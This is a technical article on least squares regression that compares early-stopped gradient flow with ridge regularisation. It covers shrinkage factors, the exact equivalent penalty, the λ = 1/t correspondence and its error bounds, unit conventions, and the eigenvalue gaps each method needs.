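# Early stopping and ridge penalties in least squares: when gradient flow matches a ridge solution, and in which directions

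## Least squares, ridge penalties and early stopping

Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model to data, chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed values. When a model has many features relative to the number of observations, the least-squares fit picks up random error along with the real pattern, which makes its predictions on new data worse. Regularisation limits how closely the model fits the data. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Early stopping runs gradient descent on the unpenalised problem and halts before the coefficients have converged.

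Early stopping and ridge penalties often produce similar fits, but *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that they "generally give different predictors". For least squares, one can calculate the difference exactly.

### Why the plain fit follows noise

Take n training examples with p features each. The design matrix X has a row for every example and a column for every feature, y is the list of n labels, and b is the vector of p coefficients. Least squares minimises

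(1/2n)||y − Xb||²

where ||·||² means the sum of squared entries. Suppose that the labels come from a true coefficient vector β plus noise, y = Xβ + noise, and that the noise terms are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance σ².

A model with as many free coefficients as examples can usually fit every label exactly, including the noise. A model with fewer coefficients still fits part of the noise. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive error formulas which imply that the average squared difference between the plain least squares fit and the noise-free values Xβ is σ²·rank(X)/n, where σ² is the noise variance, rank(X) is the number of linearly independent features and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 10 independent features, this error is 1% of the noise variance. With 500 independent features it is half,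 and with 1,000 the fit reproduces the noise completely. Friedman and Popescu (2004), in *Gradient Directed Regularization*, attribute the problem to variability in the coefficients, which differ greatly between random samples from the same population when the sample is not large compared with the number of parameters.

### Eigen-directions

This variability is very uneven. Some combinations of features are easy to estimate and others nearly hopeless, and the singular value decomposition separates them. It writes the design matrix as

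X = √n · U S^(1/2) V'

where the prime means transpose, U and V have perpendicular unit columns, and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. It follows that X'X/n = VSV'. The columns v_i of V are the eigen-directions of the data, and the eigenvalue s_i is the mean square of the data along v_i.

Friedman and Popescu use an example with two features, each with variance 1, whose covariance is 0.9. The eigen-directions are the sum and the difference of the features (scaled to unit length), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The features mostly move together, so the data contain plenty of information about the effect of their sum and little about that of their difference.

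Let c_i = v_i'b be the coordinate of the coefficient vector along v_i, and let z_i = v_i'X'y/n. Multiplying out the loss gives

(1/2n)||y − Xb||² = constant + Σ_i (s_i c_i²/2 − z_i c_i).

Each coordinate has its own term in the loss, so the problem in p unknowns separates into p problems in one unknown. When s_i > 0, the minimum along v_i is at c_i = z_i/s_i, the full least-squares fit in that direction. Its variance is σ²/(n s_i), which grows without bound as s_i approaches zero. If s_i = 0, then z_i = 0 too, the loss is flat along v_i, and the data do not determine that coordinate.

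### The ridge solution and the gradient-flow solution

Ridge regression minimises

(1/2n)||y − Xb||² + (λ/2)||b||²

with ridge strength λ > 0. Since ||b||² is the sum of the c_i², the penalty also splits by direction. Setting the derivative along v_i to zero gives (s_i + λ)c_i = z_i, hence

c_i = [s_i/(s_i + λ)] · z_i/s_i.

In matrix form, b = (X'X + nλI)⁻¹X'y.

Gradient descent on the unpenalised loss starts at b = 0 and repeatedly adds (ε/n)X'(y − Xb), where ε is the step size. Let the steps shrink while their number k grows, keeping t = kε fixed. The limit is gradient flow, a differential equation:

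db/dt = X'(y − Xb)/n, with b(0) = 0.

Along v_i it reads dc_i/dt = z_i − s_i c_i. The distance between c_i and its resting point z_i/s_i therefore decays exponentially at rate s_i, and

c_i(t) = [1 − exp(−ts_i)] · z_i/s_i.

Ali and colleagues write the matrix version as b(t) = (X'X)⁺(I − exp(−tX'X/n))X'y, where ⁺ denotes an inverse that acts only on directions with a positive eigenvalue and returns zero on the rest. Early stopping means using b(t) at some finite t.

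Both methods thus take the full least-squares fit in each direction and multiply it by a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1, which is s/(s + λ) for ridge and 1 − exp(−ts) for gradient flow. Both factors are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones, and the fitted values shrink by the same factors as the coefficients. Gradient descent with k steps of size ε has the factor 1 − (1 − εs)^k, a formula that Friedman and Popescu credit to Bishop (1995).

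Suppose that s = 1 and z = 2 in one direction, so the full fit is 2, and compare ridge at λ = 0.1 with gradient flow at t = 10. Ridge solves 1.1c = 2, which gives c = 1.818. Its factor is 1/1.1 = 0.909, so the penalty removes about 9% of the fit. Gradient flow solves dc/dt = 2 − c and reaches 1.26 at t = 1, 1.90 at t = 3 and 1.9999 at t = 10. Its factor at t = 10 is 1 − exp(−10) = 0.99995, so it leaves out about 2,000 times less of the fit than ridge does. A hundred gradient descent steps of size 0.1 would give nearly the same result, with a factor of 0.99997.

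### Bias and variance

Whether shrinking helps depends on what it removes. Hold the inputs fixed and imagine drawing the noise afresh many times. The estimate in each direction scatters around some average value. Bias is the distance from that average to the true coefficient, and variance is the size of the scatter. Expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. For a method with shrinkage factor g_i, the error along v_i is

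(v_i'β)²(1 − g_i)² + (σ²/n) · g_i²/s_i.

The table applies this to the direction we just worked through and to a weak direction with s = 0.01, again with λ = 0.1 and t = 10.

| Eigenvalue | Method | Shrinkage factor | Squared bias, as a multiple of (v_i'β)² | Variance, as a multiple of σ²/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | full fit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ridge | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 1 | gradient flow | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 | 0.9999 |
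| 0.01 | full fit | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | ridge | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | gradient flow | 0.095 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

In the weak direction, either method cuts the variance from 100σ²/n to less than σ²/n, but also removes most of the true coefficient from the estimate. This lowers the mean squared error if (v_i'β)² is below roughly 120σ²/n and raises it above that. In the strong direction, the variance is small even without either method.

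Running gradient flow for longer lowers the bias and raises the variance in every direction with a positive eigenvalue, so the total error usually falls and then rises. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014) show this in a small simulation in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*. They took 100 evenly spaced points on a V-shaped function, added noise of variance 1, and ran gradient descent with step size 0.25. They used a kernel method, which is equivalent to least squares on a long, possibly infinite, list of features. The prediction error fell quickly, reached its minimum within about 20 steps (t of about 5), and then rose. The pattern was the same for two kernels, one of which produces much smoother functions than the other.

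### Two kinds of prediction error

The formula above measures error in the coefficients. Someone who only needs predictions will care about a different quantity, and there are two candidates.

In-sample prediction error compares the fit with the truth at the training inputs: it is the expected value of ||X(b − β)||²/n, with b now the fitted coefficients. Moving from coefficients to predictions multiplies each direction's error by s_i, which gives

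s_i(v_i'β)²(1 − g_i)² + (σ²/n) · g_i².

For the full fit in the weak direction, the variance drops from 100 units to 1. The training inputs hardly vary along that direction, so even a large error in the coefficient barely changes the fitted values.

Out-of-sample prediction error is the expected value of (x₀'b − x₀'β)² for a new input x₀ drawn from the population. The weights now come from the population covariance matrix, with eigenvalues ρ_i, and a direction that looks weak in the training sample may be stronger in the population. In the extreme case, p > n, some eigenvalues s_i are exactly zero, and those directions add nothing to the in-sample error. But new inputs will usually have a component along them, and both ridge and gradient flow set the coefficient there to zero, whatever its true value. The sample's eigenvectors also generally differ from the population's, so the out-of-sample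 error does not split into one term per direction. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) splits the gap between the two errors into an excess bias and an excess variance, both due to the randomness of the new input. Measuring either error against fresh noisy labels would add σ², which no choice of coefficients can reduce.

### Implicit regularisation

Gradient flow minimises a loss with no penalty, but stopping it early still shrinks the coefficients. This is implicit regularisation, which *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) defines as an optimisation algorithm enforcing more regularity than minimising the loss would suggest. The paper traces recent interest in the subject to neural networks, which often predict well despite having far more parameters than they seem to need.

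Much of the literature on implicit regularization is about which solution an algorithm converges to. In least squares with p > n, for example, many coefficient vectors may fit the training data equally well, and gradient flow started at zero converges to the shortest of them because it never moves along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. In the comparison with ridge, implicit regularization means only the shrinkage from stopping at a finite t. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes this shrinkage, for ordinary least squares, as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and decays over training, whereas a ridge penalty stays fixed and weighs every direction equally.

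### Early history

The iteration is older than its statistical use. Landweber (1951), in *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, a dissertation, applied it to the flow around elongated bodies. The general problem is to recover a function f from g = Kf, where K is an operator that typically smooths f. Undoing the smoothing magnifies any error in g, for the same reason that dividing by a small s_i magnifies noise. Strand took up the method in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974), with the update

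f_k = f_{k−1} + DK*(g − Kf_{k−1}).

K* is the adjoint of K, the counterpart of a matrix transpose, and D is a fixed operator. If D is a number, the iteration is gradient descent on a least-squares loss. Strand studied how the iteration responds to each singular function of K and how to choose D to shape that response, which in regression terms means designing shrinkage factors.

A direct comparison with penalties came soon after. Anderssen and Prenter (1981), in *A Formal Comparison of Methods Proposed for the Numerical Solution*, treated both methods as filters for convolution equations, where the singular functions are waves of different frequencies. They worked out when the two filters coincide. For a plain penalty on squared size, in regression notation, their condition is

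s/(s + λ) = 1 − (1 − F(s)s)^k

where F(s) is a step size that may vary with frequency. So the equivalence is real, but it needs a specially built F. With an ordinary constant step ε, the equation can hold for at most one eigenvalue between 0 and 1/ε.

Neural-network researchers discovered early stopping by experiment. Morgan and Bourlard (1989), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, trained networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes and tested them on a second noisy copy of the same points. Their largest network had 128 hidden units and ten weights for every number in the training set. Between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, its training score rose from 47.2% to 91.1%, while its test score fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. In a companion study on German speech, they stopped training when the score on separate test data stopped improving. A network with ten times as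 many hidden units as the best one then scored only 3.1 percentage points lower. The formulas above do not cover these networks, which were classifiers with trained hidden layers, but the bias-variance trade-off looks the same.

Friedman and Popescu returned to regression and plotted the coefficient paths of both methods, as λ falls for ridge and as training proceeds for gradient descent. In their two-feature example, the full least-squares fit is (2, 1). Both methods fit the direction with eigenvalue 1.9 well before the one with eigenvalue 0.1, so the two coefficients start out nearly equal on both paths, which bend towards (2, 1) late. The paths almost coincide over most of their length and separate a little near the full fit. The two methods' paths also looked much alike in examples with ten features. But Friedman and Popescu matched the methods by the length of the coefficient vector,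 so their plots don't show how long to train to imitate a particular λ.

In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) describe both ridge and early-stopped gradient descent for kernel regression as "low-pass filters" that favour the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. They suggest a rough correspondence between the two, λ ~ 1/t.

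## Converting a stopping time into a ridge strength

Yao and colleagues offered λ ~ 1/t as a rough correspondence. It follows from comparing what each method leaves out of the full least-squares fit. In a direction with eigenvalue s, gradient flow leaves out the fraction exp(−ts) and ridge leaves out λ/(s + λ). Setting λ = 1/t turns the ridge fraction into 1/(1 + ts), so both depend only on the product x = ts. For small x,

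exp(−x) = 1 − x + x²/2 − …

1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …

The two series agree up to the term in x, so the methods nearly coincide in weak directions, where x is well below 1. For large x both fractions approach zero, so both methods approach the full fit. Matching the methods in weak directions requires λ = 1/t, because gradient flow keeps a fraction of about ts of the full fit there and ridge keeps about s/λ.

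Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, compares the reciprocals, exp(x) and 1 + x. Since 1 + x is the first-order Taylor approximation of exp(x), ridge is in this sense a first-order approximation to gradient flow. Because exp(x) is greater than 1 + x for every positive x, gradient flow at time t keeps more of the fit than ridge at λ = 1/t in every direction with a positive eigenvalue.

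There is another way to see why 1/t is the natural choice. Suppose we stop gradient flow at a random time u, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and average the resulting coefficients over many draws. The average keeps the fraction

∫ λ exp(−λu) [1 − exp(−us)] du = s/(s + λ)

which is exactly the ridge factor. Ridge is therefore an average over many stopping times with mean 1/λ, whereas early stopping picks one time. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, proved a step-by-step version for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from randomly drawn examples. They averaged the unpenalised iterates with geometrically decaying weights. In expectation, this average converges to the ridge solution for the population, up to a constant factor that is close to 1 when the steps are small.

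### The exact penalty behind early stopping

To find the penalty that reproduces gradient flow exactly, give each direction its own ridge strength q_i and minimise

(1/2n)||y − Xb||² + ½ Σ_i q_i c_i²

where c_i is again the coordinate of b along v_i. The shrinkage factor is now s_i/(s_i + q_i). Setting it equal to 1 − exp(−ts_i) and solving for q_i gives

q_i = s_i/(exp(ts_i) − 1).

Ali and colleagues prove in matrix form that the gradient-flow solution at time t uniquely minimises the least-squares loss plus a quadratic penalty with matrix VS(exp(tS) − I)⁻¹V'. For k gradient descent steps of size ε, with ε below 1/s₁, they give the penalty in a direction with eigenvalue s as s/((1 − εs)^(−k) − 1), which tends to the gradient-flow penalty as the steps shrink. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the equivalence to arbitrary learning-rate schedules,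 provided training starts at zero.

For small s, exp(ts) − 1 is close to ts, so gradient flow's penalty is close to 1/t. For large s, the penalty is about s·exp(−ts), which falls to zero exponentially. Ridge with λ = 1/t therefore penalizes every direction about as much as gradient flow penalizes the weakest ones. Gradient flow's penalty is 0.58/t at ts = 1 and 0.034/t at ts = 5.

The penalty decreases strictly as s grows, so different eigenvalues have different values of q. A single λ can reproduce gradient flow in every direction only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. (Directions with s = 0 don't matter, since both methods leave those coefficients at zero.) Even then, λ must be s/(exp(ts) − 1), not 1/t. Allerbo remarks that the two solution paths coincide for uncorrelated data, but this also requires the features to have equal variances. Two uncorrelated features with variances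 1 and 0.1 have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, which at t = 10 require penalties of 0.000045 and 0.058.

The exact penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. With normal noise, ridge is the best estimate under a normal prior on the true coefficients, centered at zero with variance σ²/(nλ) in every direction. Ali and colleagues point out that gradient flow is the best estimate under a different normal prior, whose variance along v_i is σ²/(nq_i). This variance is about σ²t/n in weak directions and grows exponentially with s in strong ones, so stopping early amounts to assuming that large coefficients are much more plausible in directions where the data vary a lot.

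### How far apart the factors can be

The table shows the mismatch under λ = 1/t. The last column gives gradient flow's exact penalty as a multiple of 1/t.

| ts | Gradient flow keeps | Ridge keeps | Difference | Ratio | Exact penalty × t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 1.047 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0.060 | 1.180 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.132 | 1.264 | 0.582 |
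| 1.79 | 0.833 | 0.642 | 0.191 | 1.298 | 0.359 |
| 2.51 | 0.919 | 0.715 | 0.204 | 1.285 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.833 | 0.160 | 1.192 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1.100 | 0.0005 |

The difference between the factors is 1/(1 + x) − exp(−x). Its derivative is exp(−x) − 1/(1 + x)², which is zero when exp(x) = (1 + x)². The only positive solution is x ≈ 2.513, so the largest difference is about 0.204, at s ≈ 2.51/t.

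For the ratio, maximise (1 − exp(−x))(1 + x)/x. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives exp(x) = 1 + x + x², with the solution x ≈ 1.793. The ratio there is just over 1.298, and Ali and colleagues, who found the maximum numerically, round it up to a bound of 1.2985. (The square of this number is the source of their 1.69 bound on the ratio of the two methods' errors.)

These maxima also bound the difference between whole solutions. Allerbo uses the first to show that the two vectors of fitted values differ by at most 20.4% of the length of y. By the same argument, the two coefficient vectors differ by at most 20.4% of the length of the full least-squares coefficient vector. This second bound is of little use when the full fit is mostly noise, because its coefficients may then be very large.

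The ratio gives a more useful bound for the coefficients. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) shows that the root-mean-square distance between the two coefficient vectors is at most 29.85% of the root-mean-square length of the ridge coefficients. The bound holds separately in each direction, so it also holds for any single data set. It tightens if every nonzero eigenvalue lies on the same side of 1.79/t. For example, if training stops when ts₁ = 0.1, the vectors differ by at most 4.7% of the ridge vector's length.

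Neither bound controls the part of the fit that each method leaves out. At ts = 10, this part differs between the two methods by the factor of about 2,000 found earlier. It determines the bias if a strong direction has a large true coefficient.

For other losses there is no exact formula, but 1/t still appears. In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider gradient descent from zero on any smooth convex loss, with a step size small enough that the loss never rises. They prove that the penalised loss with λ = 1/(2t), evaluated at the stopped solution, is at most the minimum of the penalised loss with λ = 2/t. By definition, it is also at least the minimum of the penalised loss with λ = 1/(2t). The two ridge strengths differ by a factor of four, so this guarantee is much coarser than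 the bounds for least squares.

### Units, scales and starting points

Mistakes about units can cause far larger errors than the mismatch in the table. The relation λ = 1/t assumes that t is measured for the loss (1/2n)||y − Xb||². Doubling the loss doubles every gradient, so the same steps cover twice as much time. For four common losses, the next table gives t after k steps of size ε. It also gives the weight α for which adding the penalty α||b||² to the loss produces ridge strength λ.

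| Loss | Time t | Penalty weight α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1/2n)·‖y − Xb‖² | εk | λ/2 |
| (1/n)·‖y − Xb‖² | 2εk | λ |
| ½·‖y − Xb‖² | nεk | nλ/2 |
| ‖y − Xb‖² | 2nεk | nλ |

If λ = 1/t, then α = 1/(2εk) in every row, so someone who adds the penalty to the same loss used in training doesn't need the table. For a penalty of the form (α/2)||b||², the weight is 1/(εk). Errors come from mixing rows, for instance by training on an averaged loss and then fitting ridge with software that uses a summed one.

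A reader can just as easily mix conventions when taking formulas from papers. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* (2025) defines gradient flow on ½||y − Xb||², so its shrinkage formula has no 1/n, and t here is n times its time. Allerbo uses summed losses for both methods. The rule λ = 1/t is correct in that paper's symbols, but a reader who takes only the λ has to divide it by n to get the λ used here. Paik and colleagues add λ||b||² to a loss scaled by 1/(2n), so their λ is half of the one here. Ali and colleagues write the ridge problem with 1/n and λ||b||² but run gradient flow on the loss with 1/(2n). Their ridge solution is the same as the one here, but a reader who runs gradient descent on the loss in their ridge problem will train for twice the intended time.

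The count k is the number of updates, not passes through the data. For stochastic gradient descent, Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani compute t as the step size times the number of updates, with each gradient averaged over its small batch. If the code sums over the batch instead, t is that product times the batch size. When the step size changes during training, t is the sum of all the step sizes, as in the general inequality of Paik and colleagues. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, which lengthens the effective time. Allerbo shows that in the limit of small steps, momentum of strength γ replaces t with t/(1 − γ), so a typical γ of 0.9 makes t ten times as large.

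Both methods also depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, so the same fit needs a hundredth of the time, or a hundred times the ridge strength. Rescaling only some of the features generally changes the eigen-directions too, and no adjustment of λ can undo that. The rule λ = 1/t assumes that both methods use the same design matrix. If the training code used raw features and the ridge software standardises them by default, the rule requires switching the standardisation off. Ridge software also usually leaves the intercept unpenalised, while gradient descent from zero shrinks it like any other coefficient. Centring the features and the labels before using either method avoids this mismatch.

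Finally, the formulas assume a start at zero. From a starting point b₀, the coordinate along v_i is

c_i(t) = [1 − exp(−ts_i)] · z_i/s_i + exp(−ts_i) · v_i'b₀.

When gradient flow starts at a nonzero b₀, early stopping pulls the coefficients towards b₀, and the matching ridge penalty is (λ/2)||b − b₀||². Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a paper on training models with labels from weaker models, note that the stopped solution is a linear function of the labels when training starts at zero, and that any other start adds an offset that needs separate treatment. For least squares, we can handle the offset by subtracting Xb₀ from the labels, fitting ridge at λ = 1/t to what remains, and adding b₀ to the resulting coefficients. Ordinary ridge on the original labels would differ most visibly from the stopped solution in directions with a zero eigenvalue, where gradient flow leaves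 the coefficients at their starting values and ridge sets them to zero.

### A worked conversion

Suppose we train a linear model on 5,000 examples with centred features and labels. All coefficients start at zero, and the loss is mean squared error. We use batches of 50 and no momentum, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 20 epochs and then 0.001 for 10 more. An epoch is one pass through the data, or 100 updates.

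The 2,000 steps of size 0.01 and 1,000 steps of size 0.001 add up to 21. Mean squared error is (1/n)||y − Xb||², without the factor of one half, so its gradient is twice as large and t = 2 × 21 = 42. The matching ridge strength is λ = 1/42 ≈ 0.024. If the ridge software minimises ||y − Xb||² + α||b||², then α = nλ = 5,000/42 ≈ 119.

Entering 0.024 instead of 119 would be a serious error, because it corresponds to a stopping time of 210,000, which for most data means almost no regularisation. Forgetting the factor of two is a smaller error, giving λ = 0.048. The last ten epochs are a third of the training but contribute only 1 of the 21 units, so leaving them out would hardly change the answer.

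The quality of the match depends on the eigenvalues. The gradient flow and ridge factors differ most near s = 2.51/42 ≈ 0.06. In a model with four features and eigenvalues 8, 0.5, 0.06 and 0.002, the match is therefore worst in the third direction.

| Eigenvalue | Gradient flow keeps | Ridge at λ = 1/42 keeps | Exact penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.997 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.0000000004 |
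| 0.06 | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.0052 |
| 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.023 |

The match is close for the largest and smallest eigenvalues and poor at 0.06, which sits almost exactly at the worst point.

### Pairing the methods in other ways

Instead of setting λ = 1/t, one can choose the λ whose ridge fit matches the stopped fit on a summary such as the length of the coefficient vector, the training error, or the effective degrees of freedom (the sum of the shrinkage factors). At λ = 1/t, ridge shrinks the coefficients more than gradient flow does in every direction, so its coefficient vector is shorter, its training error is higher, and its effective degrees of freedom are fewer. Matching any of these therefore requires a λ below 1/t.

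Assuming that the full least-squares coefficient is 1 in each of the four directions in the log above, gradient flow keeps 0.920 at s = 0.06 and 0.081 at s = 0.002.

| What the two fits share | λ | Ridge keeps at s = 0.06 | Ridge keeps at s = 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour in the weakest directions (λ = 1/t) | 0.0238 | 0.716 | 0.077 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.0101 | 0.856 | 0.165 |
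| Training error | 0.0074 | 0.890 | 0.213 |
| Coefficient length | 0.0063 | 0.905 | 0.241 |

The smaller values of λ improve the fit at s = 0.06 but worsen it in the weakest direction. When λ is chosen so that the two coefficient vectors have equal length, ridge keeps three times as much of the weakest direction as gradient flow does, so its variance there is about nine times as large.

Pairing by coefficient length can still work very well. Ali and colleagues computed the expected squared coefficient error of both methods for 500 examples with 1,000 independent Gaussian features, averaging over random true coefficients. Under λ = 1/t, the error of gradient flow was at most 1.2164 times that of ridge anywhere along the path. When they compared fits of equal coefficient length, the largest ratio was 1.0050. They left the explanation to future work. By random-matrix theory, the nonzero eigenvalues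 for features like these lie between about 0.17 and 5.8, a range of 34 to 1. The range in the example here is 4,000 to 1, and such close agreement is much less certain with a spectrum that wide.

Two fits with equal degrees of freedom have the same overall flexibility on the training inputs, but not necessarily similar predictions elsewhere. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) shows three kernel ridge fits that have the same degrees of freedom and pass through every training point. One predicts reasonably between the points, and the other two are badly off. The three fits use different kernel widths, which amounts to using different features, so the example is harsher than a comparison of ridge with early stopping on one design matrix.

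Choosing λ to match training error is convenient because most logs include that error. But matching either training error or coefficient length makes λ depend on the labels, including their noise. The shrinkage factors then change with the noise, so the bias and variance formulas, which treat them as fixed, no longer hold exactly. Choosing λ from 1/t or by matching degrees of freedom avoids this if t was fixed in advance.

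When the eigendecomposition of X'X/n is feasible to compute, using the penalty s_i/(exp(ts_i) − 1) in each eigendirection reproduces the gradient-flow solution exactly, so there is no need to choose a single ridge strength to pair with the stopping time t.

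## Placing the ridge strength between two groups of eigenvalues

The exact penalty behind early stopping takes a different value in every direction, but a single ridge strength can closely match early stopping when the eigenvalues fall into two groups. Suppose a wide gap separates the k largest eigenvalues from the small ones. If 1/t and λ both lie well inside the gap, both methods keep nearly all of the full fit in the k leading directions and very little in the rest. The two methods still differ slightly, and we can bound the difference.

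### Bounds for each group

In a leading direction, s is at least s_k. Gradient flow leaves out exp(−ts), which is at most exp(−ts_k), and ridge leaves out λ/(s + λ), which is at most λ/(s_k + λ). Both fractions lie between zero and the larger of these limits, so they cannot differ by more than that. The shrinkage factors differ by the same amount as the fractions left out. Hence

difference in the leading k directions ≤ max(exp(−ts_k), λ/(s_k + λ)).

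In the remaining directions, it is easier to compare what the methods keep. Since 1 − exp(−x) is at most x, gradient flow keeps at most ts, and ridge keeps s/(s + λ), which is at most s/λ. No eigenvalue here exceeds s_{k+1}, so by the same argument

difference in the remaining directions ≤ max(ts_{k+1}, s_{k+1}/λ).

Neither bound assumes any relation between t and λ. If λ = 1/t, the second one improves, because the two series given earlier agree up to the term in x = ts. To bound the rest, write

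1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³/(1 + x)

exp(−x) ≥ 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6

and subtract the second line from the first:

1/(1 + x) − exp(−x) ≤ x²/2 − x³[1/(1 + x) − 1/6].

The bracket is nonnegative for x up to 5, so the difference is at most x²/2. For larger x, the bound holds trivially because x²/2 is greater than 1. The difference in the remaining directions is therefore at most (ts_{k+1})²/2.

With s_k = 1, s_{k+1} = 0.001 and λ = 1/t = 0.0316, the bounds are 0.031 for the leading directions and 0.0005 for the rest. The true differences at these two eigenvalues are nearly equal to the bounds.

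In the leading directions, the bound also applies to the coefficients, so the two coefficient vectors differ there by at most 3.1% of the length of the full least-squares fit. In the remaining directions, the full fit may be very large and mostly noise, so comparing the coefficients themselves is safer. When ts and s/λ are both small, gradient flow's coefficient is about tz and ridge's is about z/λ, where z is again v'X'y/n. If λ = 0.1/t, ridge's coefficients in these directions are about ten times as large as gradient flow's, even where both methods keep only a few percent of the full fit. If λ = 1/t, the relative difference is only about ts/2.

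### Three placements

The table shows the shrinkage factors for eigenvalues 1, 0.08 and 0.001 under gradient flow stopped at t = 31.6 and under three ridge strengths.

| Eigenvalue | Gradient flow, t = 31.6 | Ridge, λ = 0.0001 | Ridge, λ = 0.0316 | Ridge, λ = 3.16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 0.969 | 0.240 |
| 0.08 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.717 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.909 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |

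At λ = 0.0001, the ridge strength lies below every eigenvalue. The methods agree in the strongest direction and diverge in the weakest, where ridge keeps 91% of the full fit and gradient flow keeps 3%. The same pattern appears when an early-stopped model is compared with a ridge model that has a tiny penalty, such as one added only for numerical stability. With a larger penalty, the two methods need not diverge outside the leading directions.

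That conclusion does not hold in general, because the difference between the two methods in the remaining directions depends on which stopping time is paired with which ridge strength. Under λ = 1/t, a ridge strength of 0.0001 corresponds to a stopping time of 10,000, not 31.6. In the middle ridge column, which follows this rule, the factors in the weakest direction agree to three decimal places. They differ most at the eigenvalue 0.08, where ts = 2.53, close to the value that maximizes the gap. They also differ by 3% at the top of the spectrum, where ridge has not quite finished fitting.

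At λ = 3.16, the ridge strength exceeds every eigenvalue, and ridge removes three quarters of the fit even in the strongest direction. In the weakest direction, the two methods' factors differ by only 0.031, but gradient flow's coefficient is about a hundred times ridge's.

Under λ = 1/t, the shrinkage factors differ by more than 0.05 only for eigenvalues between 0.44/t and 19/t. One can check a proposed replacement by multiplying every eigenvalue by t and counting the products between 0.44 and 19. If there are none, the factors agree to within 0.05 in every direction. With two groups of eigenvalues, this is possible when the smallest eigenvalue in the upper group is at least about 43 times the largest in the lower group. The value of 1/t must then lie in the gap so that the lower group is below 0.44/t and the upper group is above 19/t.

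Many spectra have no gap. If the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i², for example, then at t = 100 the third to fifteenth directions fall in the range of disagreement. Changing t moves the range along the spectrum, but some directions still fall in it unless t is so small that both methods fit almost nothing or so large that both fit almost everything the data determine.

### The gap each method needs

Gradient flow and ridge can agree even when neither separates the two groups cleanly. Suppose we want to keep at least 1 − ε of the full fit in every leading direction and at most ε in every remaining direction, for some ε below one half.

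For gradient flow, the first condition is exp(−ts_k) ≤ ε, so t must be at least ln(1/ε)/s_k. The second is 1 − exp(−ts_{k+1}) ≤ ε, so t must be at most −ln(1 − ε)/s_{k+1}. A stopping time that satisfies both exists only if

s_k/s_{k+1} ≥ ln(1/ε)/(−ln(1 − ε)).

For ridge, the conditions are λ ≤ s_k·ε/(1 − ε) and λ ≥ s_{k+1}·(1 − ε)/ε, which together require

s_k/s_{k+1} ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε)².

At ε = 0.05, gradient flow needs a gap of about 58 and ridge needs 361. The required gap grows roughly as ln(1/ε)/ε for gradient flow and as 1/ε² for ridge, so the difference between them increases as ε shrinks.

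| ε | Gap for gradient flow | Gap for ridge applied twice | Gap for ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 22 | 40 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 134 | 361 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 1,786 | 9,801 |
| 0.001 | 6,904 | 61,200 | 998,001 |

The third column is for someone who has ridge software but needs a sharper separation between the two groups of eigenvalues. The method fits ridge, fits it again to the residuals with the same λ, and adds the two coefficient vectors. The part left out is then (λ/(s + λ))², which falls much faster for large s than after a single fit. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) include this method in their comparison as iterated ridge in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*. With p rounds and λ = p/t, the part left out is (1 + ts/p)^(−p). This is ordinary ridge when p = 1, and it tends to exp(−ts), the value for gradient flow, as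 p grows.

Ridge needs the wider gap because it averages over many stopping times, as the previous section showed. About 5% of these times are shorter than 0.05/λ, which leaves little time to fit even a strong direction. Others are several times longer than 1/λ and fit more of the weak directions. Both make the separation between strong and weak directions less sharp. In *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, Jolakoski (2026) obtains the same average by resetting a single run of gradient flow to zero at random times. He proves that only exponentially distributed intervals between resets reproduce the ridge factor at every eigenvalue.

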